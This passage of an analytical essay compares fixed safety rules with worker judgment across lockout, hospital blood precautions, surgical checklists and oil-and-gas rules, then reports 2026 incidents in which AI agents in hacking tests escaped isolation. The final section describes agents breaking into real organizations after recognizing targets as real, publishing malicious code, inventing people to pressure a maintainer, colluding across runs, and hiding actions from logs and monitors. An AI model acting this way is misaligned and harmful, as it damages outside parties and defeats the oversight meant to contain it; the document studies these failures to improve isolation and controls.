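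Some machines are hard to isolate. The debarker, built in 1962, had seven places to lock, including the valve at the end of the catwalk. NIOSH suggested asking the manufacturer to redesign the system, for example with one master electrical switch and one air valve that workers could easily reach. Newer machines are somewhat easier to isolate. At the start of Parker and colleagues' study, 93 percent of machines built in 1990 or later had a lockable disconnect for every energy source, compared with 85 percent of older ones.

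Workers may also believe that a job requires power. NIOSH's 2021 publication describes a technician in Oregon who climbed inside a tall storage machine to put a roller back in place. A trainee ran the machine to move him into position, and it carried him over the top and crushed him. Investigators found that the two did not know enough about safer methods, such as moving the machine's carriers without power. Training in the lockout steps alone might not have saved him, because he also needed to know another way to do the job.

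Lockout training often misses workers who need it. In the OSHA summaries, 104 of the dead were production workers and 107 were maintenance and repair workers, although the summaries omitted the occupations of 44 percent of the victims. Many production workers are classified only as affected employees, whose training does not cover how to perform a lockout. The researchers recommended training some of them as authorized employees.

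Good training probably needs practice as well as instruction. Karimi cites a study in which workers behaved more safely once their training included feedback on their actions. Karimi also reports recommendations to keep locks close to machines, make switches easy to reach, and simplify procedures so that workers have less reason to avoid them. These changes are sensible and mostly cheap, but few studies have measured how much any of them raises compliance.

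Easier alternatives to lockout could also reduce the temptation to leave a machine fully powered. But IRSST, a Quebec workplace safety research institute, reports that the companies Chinniah's team visited often understood these alternatives poorly. Even those that understood them had skipped the required risk assessment or left it incomplete. So an easier method may add a new danger while appearing to solve noncompliance.

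Another remedy is to have a second person check the lockout. MRO Magazine describes how the paper company Domtar has one worker lock out a machine and another verify the lockout, and West Fraser requires verification of every lockout. A colleague who knew the debarker might have noticed the open air valve. But in most of the fatal accidents in OSHA's files, there was no lockout to verify. At the South Carolina mill, NIOSH recommended a checklist for each machine that both the worker and the supervisor would sign before repairs began. Such a checklist can prevent both skipped and incomplete lockouts, but only if nobody can start the job without it.

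## Fixed rules and judgment compared in other dangerous work

In the late 1980s, hospitals replaced case-by-case judgment about infectious patients with a fixed rule, and researchers counted how often staff touched blood before and after the change. These counts allow a closer comparison of rules and judgment than factory records, which show how often lockout failed or was not done, but not how workers would have fared using judgment alone.

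### Treating every patient's blood as infectious

Under *universal precautions*, hospital staff treat every patient's blood as infectious and wear gloves or other protection whenever they might touch it. Before the rule, staff took extra care mainly with patients who had a known or suspected infection. Hepatitis B was the more common danger. *Universal pandemic precautions* (Weber, Babcock and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 17,000 acute infections among health workers in 1983. HIV spread at work far less often, with 58 confirmed and 150 possible US cases from 1985 to 2013, but in the 1980s it was almost always fatal. OSHA made universal precautions mandatory in 1991.

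The older approach worked only if staff could tell who was infected. Devi, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Seroprevalence of HIV infection among the patients attending various emergency departments*, tested 400 emergency patients at an Indian hospital and found 23 with HIV. Fifteen of the 23 did not know they had it, so staff who relied on what patients told them would have taken precautions with at most eight. Symptoms would not have helped much either. Seven of the 23 had a history of fever lasting more than a month, but so do many emergency patients with other illnesses.

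Patients can also misjudge their own risk. George Washington University Hospital offered emergency patients a free rapid HIV test, and about 44 percent of those eligible declined it, according to *The Prevalence of Undiagnosed HIV Infection in Those Who Decline HIV Screening*. They declined mainly because they did not believe they were at risk, but the researchers suspected that many of them were underestimating their risk. At the time, about a quarter of Americans with HIV did not know they had it.

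Neither study had staff guess which patients were infected, so neither measured how well they judged. But staff cannot judge well without information, and often even the patients did not know whether they were infected. If operators in the earlier cost model recognized only 35 percent of dangerous sessions instead of 60 percent, a fixed rule would cost less than judgment once people followed it about 41 percent of the time, rather than 73 percent.

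### Blood exposures before and after the rule

Wong, Stotka and colleagues (1991), in *Are Universal Precautions Effective in Reducing the Number of Occupational Exposures*, gave 277 physicians at two hospitals a daily questionnaire about incidents in which a patient's blood or body fluids could have reached them. These incidents were as common after universal precautions took effect as before, at about 8.5 per physician per month of patient care. But physicians wore gloves or another barrier in 73 percent of them, up from 54 percent. Direct contacts fell from 5.07 to 2.66 a month, while incidents in which a barrier prevented contact rose from 3.41 to 5.90.

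The steady total makes this result more convincing, because both kinds of incident would probably have become rarer if the physicians had tired of reporting them. The main weakness is that the physicians were reporting on themselves, and once the rule was in force they had a reason to say they had worn gloves. There was also no comparison group, and fear of HIV might have increased glove use even without the rule.

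A second survey, *Frequency of nonparenteral occupational exposures to blood and body fluids* (1991), covered skin contact among 559 health workers before training in universal precautions and 269 afterward. Their average number of contacts with blood fell from 35.8 to 18.1 a year. The result was similar among the 200 people who responded both before and after training, so a change in who replied probably does not explain the drop.

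Both studies counted contact with blood, which is much easier to change than the number of infections. None of the workers who reported skin contact in the second survey caught HIV, and the researchers put the risk from one such contact with infected blood at no more than 0.04 percent. Needle injuries are much more dangerous, and gloves do not stop needles. Weber and colleagues credit the large fall in infections to the precautions together with the hepatitis B vaccine, preventive treatment after exposure, and safer needles, but how much the precautions contributed is unknown.

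More recent results have the same problem. At a large hospital in southern China, the share of staff who reported an exposure to possibly infected blood fell from 14.98 percent in 2016 to 4.94 percent in 2022, according to Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Occupational exposure to blood-borne pathogens among health workers at a tertiary hospital*. The hospital introduced a set of measures during that period, and the Covid-19 pandemic may also have changed how staff protected themselves.

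Compliance with universal precautions was often poor when observers measured it. At an outpatient practice with many HIV patients, observers watched 195 procedures and saw staff wear gloves in 44 percent of cases before an educational program and 49 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Senior doctors complied least. In *Universal Precautions*, Hoffman describes another observational study, in which staff mostly reported better compliance than observers saw. Staff who knew more about the precautions did not follow them more reliably.

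In the study Hoffman describes, staff were only moderately more likely to protect themselves when they knew or suspected that a patient had hepatitis or HIV. This is evidence against relying on judgment as much as against the fixed rule. Judgment works only if people recognize a danger and then act on it, and some of these staff did not act even when warned.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud for every patient. Before anesthesia, they confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, they introduce themselves by name and role and confirm that the patient has had any needed antibiotics. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the count of needles and sponges. Surgeons use judgment during the operation, but they are not supposed to skip the checklist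 because a case seems routine.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Data collectors followed patients from one to four operating rooms at each hospital, first without the checklist and then with it. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish their checklist compliance from July 2010, and nearly all adopted a checklist within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after they adopted a checklist.

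| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by nearly half in the eight hospitals, but neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death in Ontario was 0.91, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, which rules out a drop close to half but is consistent with a modest benefit. If the drop in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 percent was real, about 64 fewer patients died in the three months after adoption.

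Ontario's patients started at lower risk, since about 61 percent had outpatient procedures, compared with about 10 percent in the eight hospitals. That does not explain the difference in results, because deaths among Ontario's inpatients also showed no significant change, falling only from 1.71 to 1.58 percent. A later analysis of children's surgery in the province found complication rates of 4.08 percent before the checklist and 4.12 percent after.

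Results from individual hospitals in the first study suggest that the checklist was not the only cause of the improvement. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 percent after the checklist was introduced. At one hospital, that share was already 94 percent and did not change, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. At another, no patient received all six steps before or after the change, yet the complication rate fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent.

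Antibiotics may explain much of the improvement at the second hospital, where the share of patients who received them properly rose from 30 to 96 percent. At the first hospital, antibiotic use was already nearly perfect, so its improvement may have come from better teamwork, chance, or the *Hawthorne effect*, in which people do better work because they know someone is studying them. Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but staff could have known about the study in either case. Each hospital had also received a report on its weaknesses before introducing the checklist.

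Critics of the Ontario study mostly blamed its results on poor use of the checklist, although hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard did not believe such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. Patients' odds of dying there were much lower than before when staff completed the whole checklist, but not when staff completed only part of it.

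This comparison exaggerates the checklist's benefit. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) point out in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that staff usually skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die anyway. The same pattern made average compliance misleading in the cost model.

Another explanation is that Ontario did not require team training, which several of the more successful programs had included. But 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special program or education when they introduced the checklist, so a complete lack of preparation was not the reason. Hospitals that adopted it early, and were presumably more enthusiastic, did no better than the rest. Results were similar for longer and shorter study periods.

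Urbach and colleagues argue that the first study may have overestimated the benefit. Earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Many items on the checklist, such as confirming the patient's identity, were already standard in North American hospitals, so the checklist had less to improve there. Haynes and colleagues' data fit this explanation. In their four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

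Both sides are probably partly right. The first study likely overstated the benefit, and some of the Ontario teams reported as using the checklist may have only ticked the boxes. Separating the two explanations would require observers in the operating rooms, but Ontario relied on each hospital's staff to report whether the team had used the checklist.

### Energy isolation as a life-saving rule

Oil and gas companies apply lockout through short lists of *life-saving rules*, which workers are supposed to follow on every relevant job. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) issued 18 of these rules in the early 2010s and later cut the list to nine (IOGP, 2018). The energy isolation rule reduces lockout to identifying every energy source, locking and tagging it, and testing that no energy remains.

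IOGP says that the nine rules could have saved 376 lives between 2008 and 2017. Its analysts reached this number by reading reports of past deaths and judging whether following a rule would have prevented each one. They assigned 26 of the 405 deaths in the main analysis to energy isolation. Like OSHA's forecast of 122 prevented deaths, the estimate is based on perfect compliance. The analysis shows which hazards kill people but does not measure how much the rules achieved in practice.

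Some of the nine rules would fit almost any accident of a certain kind. The "line of fire" rule requires workers to keep out of the way of moving or falling objects, and analysts assigned it 135 deaths, more than any other rule. Anyone struck by a falling pipe was in its way, so this classification is of little use in judging whether the rule helps. The energy isolation rule is better in this respect because it specifies actions that someone can check before an accident.

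Companies also cite their own safety records. Deaths at Shell fell by 75 percent after it introduced its own rules in 2009, according to JPT's *Safety*, an article by IOGP's then executive director. The article doesn't compare Shell with similar companies, and deaths were falling across the industry. Strategy&'s *Safety and environmental management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the industry's fatal accident rate dropped from 4.94 per 100 million hours worked in 2003 to 2.38 in 2012, with much of the drop coming before IOGP's rules existed. A company's death count can also fall because its staff work fewer hours.

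Recent figures are less favorable. IOGP's members had 32 deaths in 2024, a rate of 0.77 per 100 million hours, according to JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips*. In 2025 they had 52 deaths, and Frost (2026) reports in *Monthly Reflections June 2026* that the rate rose by 75 percent. The rules were the same in both years, which shows that a few good years are weak evidence that the rules work. The increase does not show that they stopped working.

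Frost, IOGP's safety director, also reports that 85 percent of fatal incidents in 2025 involved a breach of at least one rule, and that the yearly share has ranged from 75 to 93 percent since 2018. Frost concludes that companies apply proven controls inconsistently. That may well be true, but these figures, like the lockout accident files, leave out jobs that end safely.

Independent evaluation is scarce. *Golden safety rules* (Fraser and Colgan, 2017) surveyed companies in several industries about whether such rules still work. However, Fraser and Colgan were both consultants, and a survey of companies' views cannot show whether deaths fell. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which inspects offshore platforms, has a more independent view of energy isolation. In HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), the inspector Scott Templeton says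 the problem is that people are failing to follow the procedures, not the procedures as written.

HSE's inspectors also found faults in the procedures themselves. Some company standards were weaker than national guidance, some plant drawings did not match the plant, and some instructions for applying and testing an isolation were missing or unclear. A worker who followed such a drawing exactly could isolate the wrong pipe. One IOGP member found similar problems when it reviewed 353 incidents it had provisionally labeled as human violations. In 90 percent of them, it identified causes such as unclear procedures, poor labels or a lack of resources. Companies may be reluctant to call their staff rule-breakers, but the result is consistent with what inspectors saw offshore and what NIOSH found at the South Carolina debarker.

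### Rules as limits and rules as resources

When workers break a rule, managers can blame the workers or the rule, and safety researchers are divided in a similar way. *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), a two-article research review by Andrew Hale and David Borys, compares two models of what safety rules are for.

In Model 1, experts work out the best way to do a job and management imposes it. Rules limit what fallible people may choose, and a violation is bad behavior that managers should suppress. In Model 2, rules are resources that skilled workers interpret and adapt, because no written procedure can anticipate every situation. A gap between the rule and the work might mean the rule is wrong. Model 1 suits novices and the few rules that nobody should ever break, while Model 2 suits experienced people whose work varies a lot.

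Hale and Borys draw on both models. They propose that the people who follow a rule should help write it, and that supervisors and technical experts should regularly discuss with them where it no longer fits. The rule stays binding in the meantime, but an awkward rule is more likely to be changed than quietly ignored. They offered this framework as a proposal for others to test in the field.

The two models go back to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003) that people who meet a surprise at work face a double bind. They may cause an accident by sticking to a procedure that no longer fits, or by departing from it without fully understanding the situation. Others will blame them for being inflexible in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second. Punishing departures more harshly makes people wait for stronger evidence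 before they adapt, which uses up time they may not have.

Dekker cites the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire in Montana as a case where following orders was fatal. Firefighters had been ordered to carry their tools everywhere, and those who kept them died. Improvising can be just as deadly, as it was in 1999 at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Workers there saved time by pouring uranium solution from buckets into a tank that was not designed for it. They set off a nuclear chain reaction, and two of them died.

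Dekker's main example is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed near Halifax, Canada, in 1998 and killed all 229 people on board. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. Dekker relied on a newspaper account, however, and Canada's Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the crew could not have landed at Halifax in time even if they had headed there at the first smell. The pilots did face the dilemma Dekker describes, but following the checklists probably did not cause their deaths.

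Dekker also argues that people depart from procedures about as often when work ends safely as when it ends in an accident. Aircraft mechanics, for instance, often lack the right part or enough time, and they take pride in working around the problem. Crews on US Navy aircraft carriers have a remarkable safety record even though much of their work was never written down. These cases show that skilled people can work safely without following written rules, but not how often improvisation succeeds. Dekker acknowledges that nobody yet knows how best to train people to adapt.

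The double bind is less of a problem for lockout than for an emergency checklist. A mechanic who is unsure whether the procedure fits can leave the machine off and ask someone, and an operator can usually delay the start of an agent session in the same way. A pilot with smoke in the cockpit cannot stop the plane, and a hospital that needs an agent to restore a failed records system is closer to that situation.

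Dekker also argues that rules written for the worst case do not match the work most of the time, so people face constant pressure to drift away from them. A lockout rule that treats every session as dangerous is deliberately written for the worst case. Its supporters can reply that compliance should therefore not depend on people's willingness, but then the equipment has to enforce the rule.

### Too many rules

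Organizations often add rules after an accident. After US fighter jets mistakenly shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, headquarters in Europe issued a stack of rules several inches thick. OSHwiki, a European encyclopedia of workplace safety, describes the same reaction to accidents in hobbies such as canoeing. Townsend (2013) found that the number of safety statutes doubled between 1974 and 2008, while the regulations that interpret and apply them increased a hundredfold.

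A long list of rules could weaken the important ones, because workers may forget which rules protect their lives or see so many pointless ones that they stop taking any seriously. IOGP was concerned about forgetting when it halved its list. Contractors make up more than 80 percent of the industry's workforce, and they had to learn different requirements for each client even though the dangers were much the same. Shell has since replaced its own 12 rules with IOGP's nine, according to JPT's *Transition to Industry Life-Saving Rules Embeds Human Performance in Practice*.

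Some evidence suggests that people faced with many rules choose among them or follow them only superficially. HSE found that electronic systems encouraged offshore staff to copy and paste risk assessments, which then missed hazards such as trapped fluids. MIT Sloan describes laboratory scientists who decided case by case which safety regulations were appropriate, unless all four hazards named in the regulations were present. These scientists had high status and considerable freedom, so they may simply have trusted their own expertise more than the regulations.

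None of this directly shows that adding minor rules reduces compliance with major ones. A test would require observing the same critical step, such as locking a valve, at sites with long and short rulebooks. IOGP's shorter list came close to a natural experiment, but the available figures don't show whether it improved compliance. At least 85 percent of fatal incidents in 2018 related to the rules, according to SPE's *IOGP Safety Report Shows Reduction in Fatal Accidents*, and the share was again 85 percent in 2025. This share could stay the same even if workers followed the rules much more often, as long as deaths from other causes fell equally fast.

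### Where fixed rules did well

Universal precautions had the clearest success, and they addressed a danger that staff could not see. Researchers measured both how many emergency patients had unrecognized HIV and how much contact with blood fell under the rule. The hidden danger may explain why the rule did better, but this is an inference. The before-and-after studies had no comparison group of staff well trained in selective precautions, who might also have improved.

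A glove also protects a physician who is thinking about something else, while a checklist helps only if the team listens to the answers and acts on them. Wong and colleagues' data support the claim about gloves, since the number of incidents stayed the same and barriers stopped more of them. The claim about checklists is less certain because the glove studies counted contact with blood and the checklist studies counted deaths and complications, which are much harder to reduce. Physical isolation before an agent session is more like a glove, and an operator's promise to be careful is more like a checklist.

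Measuring compliance independently matters because people overstate their own. Observers of universal precautions directly measured the gap between reported and actual compliance, and the same tendency to overstate makes Ontario's near-perfect figures suspect. But none of these studies tested whether outside checks would have made patients or staff safer.

Training and equipment probably help too. Several surgical programs that included team training reported large benefits, and exposures at the Chinese hospital fell after a combination of measures. Researchers can't say how much of the benefit came from the rule in either case. But training did not noticeably raise glove use at the outpatient practice.

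The case for having few fixed rules and allowing controlled exceptions rests on inference. Offshore, HSE expects a technically competent person who is independent of the operation to approve any departure from the isolation standard. This takes the decision away from the crew who want to restart production but still allows for the situations that worry Dekker. The arrangement is sensible, but HSE does not report whether platforms that follow it have fewer accidents.

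## AI laboratory incidents in which isolation failed

In 2026, several AI laboratories were testing agents on hacking tasks. Staff believed the agents could not reach the internet, but some could, and those agents broke into the computers of real organizations.

Before releasing a model, developers run such tests to find out how much harm it could do. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the tester hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on another computer and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it. Testers often switch off the filters that block hacking in the released product, because they would hide what the model can do. Isolation is then the main protection for everyone outside the test.

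The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that the earliest of these incidents came from different control failures, and that confusing those failures would lead to the wrong remedy. The table sorts the main cases by the state of the isolation before the agents started.

| Tester | Disclosed in 2026 | What staff believed | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Agents had no internet access | Never checked |
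| Meta | August 5 | Agents had no internet access | Apparently never checked |
| Google | September 18 | Agents had no internet access | Apparently never checked |
| OpenAI | July 21 | The sandbox blocked unauthorized access | Checked but insufficient |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 4 | Open internet access was an acceptable risk | Intentionally absent |

### An open connection at Anthropic

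On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. Staff saw signs of internet access and stopped all such tests the same day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

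The search covered 141,006 runs in which one of Anthropic's Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the model reached the internet and broke into real systems belonging to three organizations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run hacking tests for AI developers.

Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, machines in the exercises had a live internet connection, and neither company knew. The instructions also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

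No warning reached anyone at Anthropic. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its released models. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions either.

An isolation check, such as trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment, would probably have exposed the fault within seconds. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The check would have to cover every machine the agent can use during the exercise. Otherwise, it could miss an open connection, as the worker at the debarker missed the air valve.

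If Anthropic and Irregular had shared their procedures, as OSHA requires of employers and their contractors, they might also have discovered the misunderstanding. Each company could have tested the connection and signed a record of the result, much as each member of a repair crew attaches a personal lock.

### Why one in 23,501 is not the risk of a run

The past rate of six in 141,006 runs, or one in 23,501, is a poor estimate of the risk in starting another run. All six runs had the same fault from the same contractor, and four were repeats of one exercise in which the model attacked the same company. This kind of risk was almost zero for a run with no connection and far above the average for a run with an open one.

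Suppose that 1 percent of the runs, or 1,410, had an open connection. If all six runs with break-ins were in that group, they would be one in 235 of it, and there would be none among the other 139,596 runs. Before starting a run, an operator needs to know which group it belongs to, and trying a connection is a much better way to find out than relying on the average break-in rate.

The average would also be a misleading value for *p* in the earlier cost model, because *p* describes sessions without isolation and most of the 141,006 runs were presumably isolated as planned. With *p* at one in 23,501 and the model's invented loss of 10,000, the expected loss would be only 0.43 per run, so spending 20 on isolation would look wasteful even if isolation was what kept incidents rare.

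Anthropic's July search, which relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and no others as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, even though the number of known incidents had risen.

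### What the models did when targets looked real

Once the connection was open, the main remaining protection was the model's judgment. The three models in the July disclosure behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model involved, attempted an exercise whose fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that it had reached a real system, but it continued the attack each time. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

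Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly by treating the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as proof. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

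The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the target was real and unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped.

In July, Anthropic said that this pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautioned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison. In later experiments, Anthropic restarted the research model from various points in its run, and it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when researchers gave it stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

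Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and such isolation protects outsiders whether a model is mistaken or reckless.

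Newer models have improved, but their judgment alone is still not reliable enough. In a simulated test modeled on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 percent of the time. Monitoring may not catch these actions. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for dangerous intentions after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

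METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's records and staff. It had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026.

### The same fault at Meta and Google

Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into an outside organization during a capture-the-flag test. Irregular had left internet access open by mistake, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) about Meta's disclosure. The senator's office also questioned how Meta authorizes tests with reduced safeguards. An Irregular spokesperson called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

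In May, Google's model Gemini broke into three companies during another test by Irregular, which had again given a fictional company the name of a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that the model had accessed websites "it thought were part of the test". Anthropic had to withdraw a similar claim about its own models, so this explanation deserves some caution.

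Irregular said that Gemini should not have been able to get online. But a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that these tests typically had internet access, and that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, the problem began before anyone configured a machine, because the companies had not settled whether the connection should be open. Without that decision, a tester who reaches an outside website cannot tell whether isolation has failed.

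A fault at one contractor, Irregular, affected at least three developers and apparently went unnoticed from January until July. Average costs don't show this kind of shared error. But Irregular could also fix the error for all its clients by correcting its environments. Irregular says it notified the laboratories in late July and has fixed all the known problems.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack

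OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the attack, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). But agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that could reach the internet. The agents got past the technical limits by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

Staff received several warnings before the attack, which took place between July 11 and 13. The main ones appear in the technical report OpenAI published in August.

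| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents probing the internal network during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
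| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known route |
| July 7 | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

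By July 8, agents were back on the internet. They then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

An isolation check alone would not have prevented this. On July 9, an agent tried to reach the internet and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. An operator who made the same attempt before the run would presumably have got the same result and declared the sandbox safe. The agent then found another way out through the package service, which, like the debarker's air line, was a second source of danger that stayed connected. A better procedure would be to list every service the agent can reach, find out which have outside connections, and cut those as well. Without the package service,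 though, agents could not install software and so could do fewer of the tasks that OpenAI wanted to measure.

A fixed rule for stopping and restarting sessions might have helped more. Under such a rule, any sign of a connection that should be closed would automatically stop every session in the same environment, and only a named person outside the testing team could restart them. The rule would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the attack, and again on June 27, when the decision was instead left to on-call staff who may not have known what the other team had seen a month earlier.

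OpenAI stopped and repaired the service in July, but the agents escaped again through a different flaw a day after the restart. A rule that required staff only to close the known hole would have allowed the same restart. A better rule would have had to require staff to remove the service's outside connection, or to have skilled attackers try to break out of the repaired sandbox before the restart, though the attackers might also have missed the next flaw.

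OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident, which makes the same incident easier to detect in hindsight.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

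OpenAI invited METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, often after recognizing in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI said that some other agents refused to take part.

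A plan is less reliable if it depends on each agent to judge the limits of its own work. One agent that declines makes little difference if hundreds of others continue, and agents that can communicate may talk each other out of their doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". The second agent had no authority to approve anything, just as a coworker in a factory can't authorize a mechanic to remove someone else's lock.

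The agents also tampered with the evidence. METR found that in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised what it was doing, although always on a small scale. To measure compliance from its harness's records, a company therefore has to prevent agents from accessing them and compare them with independent evidence, such as network logs.

The investigation had considerable limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records. The records were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings, though METR says any important removals are marked. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that it made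 some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

Most importantly, the investigators did not examine the May training incidents or OpenAI's response, so the account of who saw the warnings and who let the tests continue comes from OpenAI. The company has an interest in how it is portrayed, but much of the account is unflattering, which makes it more believable.

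### Open internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations.

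In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

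Ten runs in 122 is about one in 12, roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's July figure. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, in 35 runs. These figures come closer to showing what happens without isolation, but the runs were not independent either, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI's count also includes failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

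An isolation check would have found nothing wrong, because AISI intended the connection to be open. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. The shuttle engineers had grown used to damage they could see, whereas AISI's test conditions stayed the same while the agents became more dangerous.

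A fixed procedure could have started with no internet access and allowed only the sites needed for the required tools. It could also have made approval expire whenever a more capable model was introduced. AISI has since decided that staff must actively justify internet access. Another possible rule is to pause open-internet tests after a serious incident elsewhere. It would have applied here, since the unauthorized actions began on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. However, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed sandbox, while AISI's already had internet access.

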